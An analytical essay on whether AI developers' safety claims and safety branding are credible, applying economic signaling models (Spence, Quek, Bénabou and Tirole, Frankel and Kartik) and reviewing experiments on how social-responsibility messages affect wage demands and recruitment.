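# Safety branding by AI developers: private returns and the credibility of safety claims

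## What a safety claim can tell outsiders, and why its cost matters

Companies that develop advanced AI often present themselves as careful about its risks. They publish policies on dangerous capabilities, pay for safety research, hold products back, and promise to stop work under stated conditions. Each such statement, promise or visible act is a *safety claim*. *Safety branding* is the sustained use of safety claims to build a reputation with staff, customers, investors, governments or the public.

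A reputation for safety has commercial value. It may help a developer hire people who worry about AI, sell to cautious companies, and get a friendlier hearing from officials. This makes safety claims harder to interpret, because a developer that did not care about safety would also have reasons to make them. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1970s, usually in the case of job seekers. Their central result is that an audience learns from a claim when making it would cost more for those who lack the claimed quality than for those who have it.

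### One promise, several audiences

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was an early *safety framework*, meaning a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and attached security and deployment measures to each level. It promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to comply with those measures. (It dropped the promise in 2026, as the research organization GovAI noted in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.)

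A job applicant who read the promise in 2023 would have wanted to know whether the company's leaders would give up revenue for safety. A corporate buyer worried instead about whether a pause could take away a product it relied on. Anthropic assured customers in the announcement that the policy would not disrupt access to its products. Legislators wanted to know whether companies would restrain themselves without a law. Anthropic repeated the promise for the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

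None of these readers could infer much from the wording alone. A developer would write such a sentence whether it intended to pause, expected never to reach the trigger, or planned to revise the policy when the trigger got close.

### Why outsiders cannot simply check

Outsiders can test some safety claims directly. For example, a customer can measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. But to check the pause promise, an outsider would have to know what the newest model can do, which safeguards are in place, and whether training continued after a worrying test result. All of this is internal to the company. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to publishing evaluation results after deployment "where possible", but the quarterly report on compliance, including any deficiencies, went to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults on changes to the policy.

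Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to observe. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) addressed this problem after an AI-driven cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. According to CSET's *AI Governance*, she argued in *Fortune* that oversight has to extend beyond pre-release testing to the systems that companies use themselves.

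The difficulty is worst for negative claims. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how one government could reassure another about its AI. The second government would have to believe that the systems it knows about lack dangerous capabilities or propensities, and that there are no others. They think verifying that there are no others might require tracking large amounts of computing power, which job applicants and corporate buyers cannot do.

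Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that a good benchmark score does not always mean reliable performance in the real world. Scores given by outsiders may also rest on what the developer chose to write down. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, the scorers gave Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, and cited the company's own description of Claude 4. That is a reasonable way to score disclosure, but it does not confirm that the disclosure is accurate.

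Outside checks have become stronger since 2023. Anthropic announced that from April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request external review of the company's Risk Reports and had to approve the reviewers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has sections on the reviewers' access and on redactions. An applicant or a legislator still depends on what the reviewers could see and what the company lets them publish.

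### Cheap talk, signals and Spence's students

A *signal* is an observable act that others use to infer something they cannot see. *Cheap talk* is a statement, such as "We take safety seriously," that costs almost nothing to make, whether or not it is true.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) showed that a listener can learn from a speaker's cheap talk, meaning costless messages, when their interests partly coincide. The further their interests diverge, the less precise the messages become, until the listener learns nothing. A sincere developer and a worried applicant share some interests, but an insincere developer wants to hire the same applicant and can use the same words.

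The standard account of how an audience can do better comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. The lecture slides *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model* give a numerical example. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, regardless of education. Education of length *y* costs the less productive workers *y*, because they find it harder, and the more productive workers *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

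Suppose the threshold is 1.5. A less productive worker who studies earns 2, pays 1.5 and keeps 0.5, which is less than the 1 on offer without studying. A more productive worker pays only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so employers who set wages by education pay workers according to their productivity. The same happens at any threshold *y\** between 1 and 2, because a less productive worker who studies keeps 2 − *y\**, which is less than 1, while a more productive worker keeps 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1.

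Suppose instead that education costs both groups the same. Nobody studies if it costs 1.5, and everybody does if it costs 0.5. Employers cannot tell the workers apart in either case, even though 1.5 is twice what education cost the productive workers before. When the costs do differ, raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the productive workers' cost from 0.55 to 0.95, but employers learn nothing more.

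Economists call the requirement behind this result the *single-crossing condition*. In words: each additional unit of the signal must cost the type that the audience is looking for less than it costs the other type. (The name comes from a diagram in which the indifference curves of the two types cross only once.)

A large safety budget is not obviously harder for a careless developer to fund than for a careful one, since fifty safety researchers draw the same salaries whoever employs them and whatever the motive. A promise to let outside evaluators examine the newest model and publish their findings comes closer to separating the two. Either developer would lose some privacy, but one that had skipped the safety work would also lose its reputation.

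Even a signal that meets the condition may not make the world safer. In Spence's model, education does not make workers more productive, and Autor (2016), in lecture notes on the model, points out that people can have an incentive to disclose information that benefits them but has no social value. Similarly, a developer could prove its sincerity with an expensive gesture without making its models safer. A developer's silence about safety is also ambiguous. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2017) let some employers observe workers' types directly but imperfectly, and found that some highly productive workers then forgo the signal. Likewise, a careful developer that deals mostly with expert customers may have little need to advertise its care.

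The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock applies this way of thinking to AI companies in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023). She uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers can express that their technology and methods serve society. She asks how *fakeable* each signal is, meaning how easily a developer could send it successfully without the conduct behind it. In her examples from biology, a gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, and a gazelle that is not agile can hardly do the same. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, which harmless frogs copy. A page of ethical principles is more like the frogs' colors, because a developer can publish one without following it.

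Rosenstock regards cost and fakeability as two views of the same thing, which seems right, because an act that the wrong type of sender cannot perform is the extreme case of an act that costs that sender more. She also explains why misleading signals can last. Audiences normally stop believing a signal that has fooled them often enough, but developers know far more than their audiences, and an audience that never discovers the deception has no reason to stop believing.

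### Four ways for a signal to cost something

Political scientists have sorted costly signals by how the sender pays for them. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, asks whether the sender pays now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The answers give four kinds:

- *Sunk costs*: the sender pays at once and cannot recover the money.
- *Tied hands*: the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word.
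- *Installment costs*: the sender pays later, whether or not it keeps its word.
- *Reducible costs*: the sender pays at once but can recover the cost by following through.

In its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*, CSET applied these categories to AI. Quek tested how people respond to them. In December 2017 he told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory. Each respondent read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

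| Kind of cost | AI example from CSET | Average rating in Quek's experiment at a cost of 0 / 2 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | 3.42 / 2.99 / 4.27 |
| Tied hands | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | 4.45 / 4.18 / 4.91 |
| Installment | Sustained verification; accounting for the use of AI chips | 4.00 / 3.85 / 4.35 |
| Reducible | Investment in more interpretable models | 3.11 / 4.04 / 4.95 |

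Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is a nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Anthropic's promise to pause tied its hands to the extent that breaking it in public would hurt the company. The same policy also carried installment costs, because the company committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. Delay can also be costly, as when Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude before releasing it in 2023.

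Outsiders may misjudge any of these costs. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A six-month delay looks expensive to an official, but it costs a developer little if the product needed another six months of work anyway.

Reducible costs matter most for safety branding. In Quek's example, a government builds bomb shelters during a crisis. It pays for them now but will suffer fewer losses if war comes, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Research on interpretability, which aims to make a model's inner workings understandable, can work in a similar way. The developer pays for the research first and recovers some of the money if it later uses the tools and they catch faults before customers do.

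A developer may also have a *private return*, which is what it gains by making a safety claim rather than staying silent. If applicants, customers or officials reward safety, a testing laboratory that looked like a sunk cost also attracts recruits, and a delay that looked like lost revenue also earns goodwill. Other kinds of cost then start to resemble reducible costs.

The resemblance is only partial because, in Quek's definition, the sender recovers the cost only by following through. That condition determines how much an audience can learn. Suppose two developers each spend 10 on a safety program, and one quietly closes its program. If the reward of 10 arrives years later, and only for a developer that kept its program going, the one that closed its program loses 10 and the other loses nothing, so an outsider could learn a good deal. If the reward arrives with the press release, both developers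 recover their money before either has followed through, and the program becomes a form of cheap talk.

Audiences may give credit for small sacrifices that the sender expects to earn back. In Quek's experiment, a low reducible cost, which the sender recovers if it keeps its word, raised credibility from 3.11 to 4.04, while a low cost of the other three kinds did no better than none. Quek conjectures that respondents saw recovering the cost as a reason for the sender to keep its word. But he had told them as a fact that the refund depended on it, and a job applicant judging an AI company's safety claim is not told that. The experiment is also weak evidence about AI companies because it concerned military threats between imaginary countries and measured what people believe rather than what they would be right to believe.

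### Sincere and insincere developers

Spence divided workers into two types, and an argument about safety claims needs to divide developers in a similar way. A *sincere developer* would bear some cost to reduce risk even if nobody rewarded it. An *insincere developer* makes safety claims only for the rewards, and drops the conduct when the rewards end. Rosenstock objects to such divisions because nobody can detect intentions, but these definitions depend on conduct, which outsiders can sometimes observe after the rewards have gone.

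Nearly every real developer has mixed motives. When Anthropic announced its policy, it said it hoped a common standard would start a "race to the top" among developers, and in the next paragraph it reassured its customers. Neither statement makes it insincere, since a developer can welcome a reward and still be willing to act without one. It is harder to judge how much a developer would sacrifice for safety. A company might give up a month of revenue to reduce a risk but refuse to give up its place among the leading developers. Its commitment is then sincere only up to a point, and an observer who has only seen it give up the revenue can't tell whether it would also give up its position.

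Developers also change. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem: formal models usually assume that a sender's type is fixed, but in practice leaders are replaced or change their minds. Their subject is governments, though a company founded by worried researchers can also drift as it gains investors and competitors. Some critics think Anthropic has drifted. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a summary of a post whose author claims that the company's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later pushed it. Anthropic had described its 2023 commitments as a "current best guess" that it expected to revise, which helps to defend changes to the policy but hardly covers an earlier understanding about the frontier. For an applicant today, a costly act from years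 ago is therefore evidence about the people who ran the company then.

Sincerity doesn't guarantee competence either. Rosenstock draws on the philosopher Karen Jones, who holds that a trustworthy party must be both competent in the matter at hand and responsive to the fact that others rely on it. A sincere developer could keep a promise to pause and still cause a disaster because its tests missed the capability that should have triggered the pause. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet establish a true upper bound on a generative model's capabilities. A buyer who mainly wants a reliable product might therefore do better with a competent but insincere developer, at least as long as reliability is profitable.

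### Branding, safetywashing and honest advertising

Safety branding can consist entirely of accurate claims about real work, but critics sometimes dismiss all of it as *safetywashing*, which means presenting ordinary or empty work as safety. A developer safetywashes if it relabels routine product improvement as risk reduction, or announces a safety team that has no budget. Sincerity doesn't determine whether a developer safetywashes. It might run an excellent testing program only because customers pay for it and still describe the program truthfully, or it might care about safety and overstate what its research has achieved.

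Honest advertising is safety branding whose claims are true and give buyers a fair picture. Giving a fair picture is the harder requirement. Rosenstock observes that companies can stress a product's good result on one measure and omit its poor result on a related one, and that people usually regard this as normal business rather than deception. Buyers can correct for such omissions when they can test the product themselves, but they cannot test a promise about how a company will behave in a future emergency.

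## Net cost: how private returns change what a claim reveals

A buyer who cannot test a developer's promise can still ask what the developer would lose by making it falsely, which depends partly on what the promise earns. A claim's *gross cost* is what it costs the developer before counting any private return, and its *net cost* is the gross cost minus that return. If a testing program costs $10 million a year and the reputation it creates saves $8 million on recruitment, the net cost is $2 million. If the reputation saves $12 million, the net cost is negative and the developer gains $2 million.

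### A model with two developers

The model below is a deliberate simplification, built for this discussion and not taken from the literature. A sincere developer and an insincere one each decide whether to make a safety claim or stay silent. Their choices depend on these quantities:

- *R* is the private return, which is the same for both.
- *k* is what the sincere developer pays to do what it claims.
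- *v* is what doing so is worth to the sincere developer, apart from any reward.
- *x* is what the insincere developer pays for the appearance, such as a policy document and a small team.
- *q* is the chance that outsiders discover an empty claim, and *L* is the loss that follows. Their product, *qL*, is the *exposure cost*.

A sincere developer that makes the claim gains *R* + *v* − *k*, so it claims when *R* ≥ *k* − *v*. An insincere developer gains *R* − *x* − *qL* on average, so it claims when *R* ≥ *x* + *qL*.

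Let *k* = 10, *v* = 6, *x* = 1, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 20. The sincere developer's threshold is then 10 − 6 = 4, and the insincere developer's is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.

| Private return *R* | Sincere developer's gain from claiming | Insincere developer's gain from claiming | Who claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −2 | Neither |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Only the sincere developer |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | Both |

A return of 4.5 produces a *separating* outcome. An audience that knows these numbers can infer that a developer who makes the claim is sincere and one who stays silent is not. A return of 8 produces a *pooling* outcome, in which both developers make the claim and the audience learns nothing. Someone who thought a developer 30% likely to be sincere before hearing the claim should still think so afterwards, and should not lower that estimate because the claim is profitable.

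The sincere developer in this example values the safety work at 6, but the work costs 10, so without a return of at least 4 it would neither do the work nor make the claim. Below that return, observers cannot learn which developer is sincere. If the sincere developer valued the work at 10 or more, it would do the work without any return, and the claim would distinguish the two developers at any return from 0 up to 5.

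Net cost explains the pattern because an insincere developer makes a claim only if its net cost is zero or less, while a sincere one accepts a net cost of up to *v*. When the return is 8, the sincere developer has a net cost of 2 and the insincere one has a net cost of −3, so both make the claim. The audience could tell them apart if it saw how much each spent, but it sees only the claims.

### Equal returns and unequal ones

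Subtract the insincere developer's gain from the sincere developer's, and *R* cancels out:

(*R* + *v* − *k*) − (*R* − *x* − *qL*) = (*x* + *qL*) − (*k* − *v*) = 5 − 4 = 1

Because both developers collect the same return, the sincere one gains 1 more from claiming than the insincere one does, whether the return is 3 or 300. Once the return exceeds the higher threshold, both make the claim, so the claim no longer shows which developer is sincere.

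Something similar would happen in Spence's model, at the threshold of 1.5, if a government paid a grant of 1 to everyone who studied. A less productive worker who studied would then keep 1.5 instead of 0.5, which is more than the 1 available without studying. Education would still be harder for that worker, but it would no longer distinguish the more productive workers. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, credit Jerker Denrell with showing in 1998 that money or side benefits can destroy a separating outcome.

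To change the order of the thresholds, something has to differ between the two types. There are at least three candidates:

- *The cost of imitation.* If audiences accept a policy page, *x* is close to zero. If they insist on tests by outsiders, an insincere developer might have to spend 6 to look convincing. Its threshold would rise to 10, and a return of 8 would separate the types again.
- *Exposure.* If the chance of discovery rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the insincere developer's threshold would rise from 5 to 11. If the chance fell to 0.1, the threshold would drop to 3, below the sincere developer's 4, and the claim could count against whoever made it.
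- *Different returns.* Suppose recruits who care about safety soon notice an empty program and leave. A sincere developer might then collect 8 and an insincere one only 4, which would not cover its costs of 5. The difference could also go the other way if insincere developers were better at turning a reputation into sales.

### The return depends on what the audience believes

So far *R* has been a fixed number. In practice, applicants accept a lower salary, or customers a higher price, because the claim has changed their minds about the developer. *R* should therefore be smaller when the claim changes their minds less.

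Bayes' rule gives how much a claim should change an applicant's estimate that a developer is sincere. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers are sincere, and 95% of the sincere ones (285) and 10% of the insincere ones (70) make a certain claim. Of the 355 developers making the claim, about 80% are sincere, so an applicant who hears it should raise their estimate from 30% to about 80%.

If 90% of the insincere developers (630) make the claim, the sincere share of those making it falls to 285 out of 915, or 31%. The claim then raises the applicant's estimate by only one percentage point. Silence becomes more informative than the claim, because only 15 of the 85 silent developers (18%) are sincere. When nearly every developer publishes a safety framework, publishing one earns little credit, but a developer without one looks bad.

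Bénabou and Tirole call these two effects honor and stigma. Honor is how far a good deed raises someone's reputation above the average, and stigma is how far failing to do it lowers their reputation below the average. As more people take part, honor fades, but stigma can grow quickly if only a few people have very low public spirit, because those who still abstain are increasingly the least public-spirited. In their model, this growing stigma can push nearly everyone to take part.

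Bénabou and Tirole also consider cases where some people have no choice about taking part. Abstaining carries less stigma if observers know that some people could not take part, and taking part earns less honor if some people had to and observers cannot tell which. In the same way, a developer that published a safety framework because a large customer demanded it would reduce the credit given to developers that published one unprompted.

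The two-type model can include the feedback between belief and reward. *W* is how much more a developer would gain if the audience were certain it was sincere than if the audience were certain it was insincere. The actual return rises in proportion to the audience's belief that the developer is sincere. In this example, the thresholds remain 4 and 5, 30% of developers are sincere, and the audience treats silence as proof of insincerity.

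If *W* is 4.5, only sincere developers make the claim, and the audience believes them completely. If *W* is 8, insincere developers start making it too, because they would gain 8 at a cost of 5. As more of them do, the audience's belief falls, and so does the return. They stop joining when the return has dropped to 5, the cost of the claim. At that point, 26% of insincere developers make the claim, and an audience that hears it should be 62.5% confident that the developer is sincere (5 divided by 8).

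| Value of certain sincerity, *W* | Share of insincere developers that claim | Audience's belief after a claim | Actual return *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 26% | 62.5% | 5 |
| 10 | 43% | 50% | 5 |
| 20 | 100% | 30% | 6 |

As *W* rises, the claim gradually loses its meaning, but the return hardly changes. An outsider who measured only what safety claims earn could therefore easily underestimate how much audiences would pay for genuine safety. Developers of both types could still earn a return of 8 if *W* were about 27, or if the audience had not noticed how many insincere developers were making the claim. The second case is plausible given Rosenstock's point that audiences often never find out that a signal has misled them.

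Trust can also undo some of the benefit of better measurement. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) find that making a performance measure harder, but not impossible, to game can increase gaming if the market uses the measure to set prices, such as wages or credit terms. This happens when differences in gaming account for most of the variation in scores. The market then trusts the improved measure so much more that gaming it becomes more rewarding, even though it is harder. The problem does not arise where the measure only ranks candidates for a fixed number of places. A safety rating that raised the price customers would pay for a model looks more like the first case, and a competition for a fixed number of government contracts looks more like the second.

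### How rewards spoil good deeds

The two-type model treats sincerity as yes-or-no, while Bénabou and Tirole let motives vary by degree. In their model, people do good deeds partly because they care about the cause, partly for the reward, and partly so that others will think well of them. Observers see only how much each person does and must infer the motives from that.

A large contribution that brings no reward is good evidence that the person cares about the cause. If the contribution is rewarded, it might come from someone who cares a lot or from someone who likes money, so observers should give it less weight and rely more on what they already believed about people in general.

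In the simplest version, caring about the cause and liking money are unrelated, both follow a bell curve, and everyone cares equally about their reputation. The weight that observers should give to the deed is then

1 / (1 + *b*²*θ*²)

where *b* is the reward per unit of good deed, and *θ* measures how much people vary in their liking for money compared with how much they vary in caring about the cause. Let *θ* be 1. With no reward the weight is 1, and observers can read the person's concern for the cause directly from the deed. With a reward of 1 the weight is a half, and with a reward of 2 it is a fifth. For a safety claim, *θ* is large if outsiders are more uncertain about how much a developer wants revenue than about how much it cares about safety, and a small reward would then do more damage.

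Paying people for a good deed can lead them to do less of it, because observers then give them less credit. Bénabou and Tirole compare this prediction with an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor program. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When offered about $7, only 30% did, but 53% agreed when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity. The men's figures were 28%, 37% and 33%. The women's behavior fits the theory if, as Bénabou and Tirole have to assume, they care more than the men about appearing compassionate. The experiment didn't measure what observers thought of the participants, so it supports the inference about motives only indirectly.

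The theory predicts a particularly sharp change when the net cost of a deed reaches zero, so that any further payment leaves the person better off for doing it. Until then, taking part shows a willingness to give something up, but past that point observers may start to see it as a sign of greed, provided that people mind looking greedy. The payment needed to reach that point can be substantial, because it depends on what else the person could have done with the time.

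Publicity has a similar effect to money. If people differ in how much they want to look good, a widely publicized deed might come from someone who cares mostly about publicity. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that, once visibility is already high, the weight observers should give a deed falls with the two-thirds power of its visibility. A deed that becomes eight times as visible should count for about a quarter as much. By this reasoning, a developer that announces its safety work in a national campaign gives outsiders weaker evidence of its motives than one whose similar work comes to light by accident.

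Bénabou and Tirole show that refusing the reward, as the women in effect did when they gave their fee to charity, may not work either. They consider a population in which some people care intensely about their image and others not at all. Those who don't care have no reason to refuse money, so anyone who refuses it looks like someone who cares about appearances. People concerned with their image therefore do better by accepting the reward and blending in. A developer that publicly gave up the commercial benefits of its reputation could likewise be suspected of caring about appearances.

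### Higher stakes and muddled information

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) reach a related conclusion by distinguishing a person's *natural action*, what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, from their *gaming ability*, which determines how easily they can do more than that. Observers want to learn the natural action but see only what the person actually does. As the stakes rise, what they see reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

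An AI developer's natural action would be the safety work it would do if no applicant, customer or official were watching. Gaming ability covers more than a talent for public relations. In slides on their later work, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020), Frankel and Kartik describe it as including skill at manipulation, the private gain from a better result, and willingness to cheat.

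In the simplest version of the model, a developer's visible conduct equals its natural action plus the product of its gaming ability and the strength of the incentive. Suppose one developer has a natural action of 6 and a gaming ability of 1, and another has a natural action of 3 and a gaming ability of 4.

- With no incentive, outsiders see 6 and 3, and rank the two correctly.
- With an incentive of 1, they see 7 and 7, and cannot tell them apart.
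- With an incentive of 2, they see 8 and 11, and rank them the wrong way round.

Such reversals need not dominate in a whole population. If natural action and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally, more visible safety work still suggests a higher natural action on average, but the weight this evidence deserves falls from 1 to a half to a fifth as the incentive rises from 0 to 1 to 2. These figures match those in Bénabou and Tirole's example because the two models share the same simple structure, with gaming ability here replacing the liking for money in theirs. If developers with low natural actions tended to be better at gaming, a strong enough incentive could make more visible safety work a sign of a lower natural action on average.

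The single-crossing condition, which lets employers infer ability from education in Spence's model, fails here. When people differ in two respects and observers see only one action, either difference can lead to a high level of that action, so no threshold cleanly sorts people by either one.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing someone's conduct to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. The same can happen when one safety claim reaches several audiences. In the two-type model, a claim might at first earn 4.5, all of it through easier hiring. Only the sincere developer makes the claim at that return, so applicants can rely on it. If corporate customers then start to reward the claim with business worth 2, and officials with goodwill worth 1.5, the total return rises to 8 and both developers make the claim. Applicants can no longer use it to identify the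 sincere developer, although nothing about hiring has changed.

Audiences could protect themselves by responding less strongly to what they see. In the follow-up paper *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider a decision-maker who sets a reward for each unit of visible conduct. Someone unaware of gaming might set it at 1. Once people have learned to game the reward and the decision-maker has adjusted it to their behavior, it might settle at 0.7. The best choice is lower still, perhaps 0.6. People then game less, and their conduct becomes informative enough that a reward of 0.75 would seem justified. The decision-maker has to resist raising it, because people would then game more.

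A government that buys AI systems on a large scale might be able to stick to a policy of giving safety claims less weight than they warrant, but a job applicant can't, because doing so wouldn't change any developer's behavior and would only lead the applicant to choose a worse employer. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks. When many lenders compete, one that underused credit scores would put itself at a disadvantage.

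### Assumptions that fit AI developers badly

In each of these models, the audience knows how large the return is, but applicants to an AI company rarely know how much its safety reputation saves on salaries or adds to sales. In the two-type model, someone who thinks the return is 4.5 when it is 8 will take an empty claim as proof of sincerity. A critic who makes the opposite mistake will dismiss a claim that only a sincere developer would have made. Outsiders therefore need evidence about both the return and the cost to judge a claim.

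The Bayes calculation needs a starting estimate of how likely a developer is to be sincere, but too few companies develop the most advanced models for anyone to get that estimate by counting. An admirer might start at 70% and a critic at 10%. If 95% of sincere developers and 90% of insincere ones make a claim, hearing it raises the admirer's estimate to 71% and the critic's to a little under 11%. The two still disagree about the developer about as much as before, even if they agree on everything about the claim.

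Frankel and Kartik treat gaming as pure waste, an assumption that is often wrong for safety work. An insincere developer that hires testers to impress customers may still find real faults. They note in their slides that if such effort is productive, the decision-maker should reward visible conduct more strongly. This weakens the case against rewards. A government that wants safer models this year may reasonably pay for safety work that reveals nothing about motives. The risk is that an insincere developer will stop the work without warning when the payments stop.

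Audiences may also want to know something other than the natural action. Frankel and Kartik point out that their result reverses if the decision-maker wants to learn about gaming ability, and higher stakes then make conduct more informative. Part of gaming ability is how strongly someone responds to incentives, which a regulator might want to know when deciding whether fines would work.

Bénabou and Tirole were writing about individuals, not companies. A company's founders may care about safety while its investors don't, so *v* may be the outcome of an argument rather than a fixed preference. Companies also may not calculate their claims this way. Rosenstock suggests viewing signals partly as a result of selection, in which companies whose signals bring in money and staff survive and are copied, whether or not anyone planned it. She also warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with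 competitive success.

Selection would make the sincere developer's position worse than the thresholds suggest, because *v* provides no income. With a return of 8, the sincere developer is satisfied with its choice but loses 2 in money, and it would need a return of 10 to break even. The insincere developer makes 3 on average after allowing for exposure. Unless the sincere developer's safety work also saved money or its investors shared its concern, it would fall further behind with every claim it honored.

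## Recruitment: what a safety reputation is worth in hiring

A reputation for safety can lower a developer's labor costs. If people who worry about AI believe a developer's safety claims, some will work there for less than they could earn elsewhere. Others will apply who otherwise wouldn't have, or will stay longer. The savings are part of the private return on safety work, and may cover part of the shortfall when that work costs more than it earns.

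The size of the saving depends on how many people the developer needs. Suppose 1,000 suitable engineers would take 20% less pay to work for a careful company, another 2,000 would take 10% less, and many more want the full market rate. A company that needs 800 engineers and pays them all on one scale can offer 20% below the market. If it grows to 2,500, it can offer only 10% below, because it also needs people from the second group. Past 3,000 the discount disappears, even for engineers who would have accepted less. A rival with an equally believable claim would also shrink the discount, since the two companies would bid against each other for the same people.

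### Scientists who pay to publish

Economists were measuring such wage discounts long before AI companies competed for staff. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) used job offers to postdoctoral biologists to test whether employers that gave them more room to do science also paid them less.

A simple comparison of salaries can hide the trade-off, because the most able scientists tend to be offered both more money and more freedom. Suppose an able biologist has two offers of $90,000 from employers that allow publishing and one of $100,000 from an employer that doesn't. A less able biologist has one offer of $60,000 with publishing and two of $70,000 without. Offers average $80,000 with or without publishing, although each biologist would have to give up $10,000 a year to publish. Stern therefore compared offers made to the same biologist, and found that jobs with more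 scientific freedom paid less. The result also held among jobs outside universities, but it depended on making the comparison this way.

The discount does not apply to everyone. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for work. Some were unwilling to give up publishing, but others did not value it enough to accept lower pay.

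Publishing is also an imperfect stand-in for safety, because it helps a biologist's own career, even at later employers, whereas a developer's caution mostly benefits other people. Experiments on socially responsible employers are closer to the case of AI.

### Wage demands after a few sentences about good intentions

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments in online job markets, with workers who did not know they were in a study. In the first, a fictitious company recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small tasks, and told some of them about its charitable giving. Everyone then marked which payments, from 0 to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute job. The company drew a payment at random and gave the job only to those who had agreed to that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating the lowest payment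 they would accept.

The 342 workers who had read a message about charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents asked by the 92 who had not. The difference was only marginally significant. The best workers, those with perfect approval ratings, responded much more strongly. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than the rest, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

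In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised larger data-entry jobs on the freelancing site Elance. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment and hoped they would support its efforts. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among applicants who had not read this.

That figure is probably too high. There were only 79 applicants, and a few very large bids raised the average of the group without the message. With controls for the applicants' characteristics, the message lowered bids by $49, but by only $28 to $33 when Burbano excluded the extreme bids. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may also have affected the bids.

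Even the smaller figures matter, because the start-up had only stated an intention. It had offered no evidence and accepted no penalty for failing to follow through, yet it earned a private return before anyone could have checked the claim.

Burbano also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they had interpreted the message. In response, 46% agreed that it signaled a trustworthy employer, and 45% that it signaled the company would pay the promised bonus. Workers who thought the company would treat them well asked for about 4 cents less than those who didn't. These are correlations, but they suggest that people with no interest in charity may still prefer an employer that appears charitable. An engineer who is indifferent to AI risk might likewise choose a developer with a safety reputation, expecting it to keep its promises to staff as well as to the public.

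### More applicants, and faster ones

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List founded a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They sent job descriptions to 1,103 people who had answered a short first advertisement, and randomly varied the wage and whether the description presented the company as socially responsible. The table shows the share who then applied.

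| Wage offered | Ordinary description | Description with social message |
|---|---|---|
| $11 an hour | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 an hour | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The message increased applications by about a quarter, and raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour, or 36%, increased them by about a third. The paper's abstract calls the two effects comparable, though by these figures the message's effect was about three quarters as large. Still, the company attracted nearly as many applicants at $11 with the message as at $15 without it.

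Among the 170 people who took the job, Hedblom and colleagues estimate that those recruited with the message completed each item about 15% faster and were slightly more accurate. Reminding people of the company's good works during the job also cut active time per item by 24%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Hedblom and colleagues calculate that for a company with more than 411 such workers, better recruits alone could make it profitable to spend $1 million a year on social responsibility, or about $2,400 per worker.

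The jobs in these experiments, such as data entry, were very different from AI research. They lasted minutes or days and paid little, and the messages concerned ordinary good works rather than the risks of the employer's own product. Researchers at leading AI companies have several offers to choose from, receive much of their pay in shares, and can ask friends what an employer is like, so they may respond less to a statement of good intentions. But they can also more easily afford to choose a job for its mission, and a developer that depends on a few outstanding researchers would gain a lot if the best workers respond most, as they did in the first of Burbano's experiments.

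The same kind of message can also make workers behave worse. List and Momeni (2017) hired more than 3,000 people for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and reported that 20% more of them shirked their main duties when the employer introduced social responsibility. The published version, under the same title, describes more than 1,500 workers and a 24% increase. Both versions attribute this to *moral licensing*, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad.

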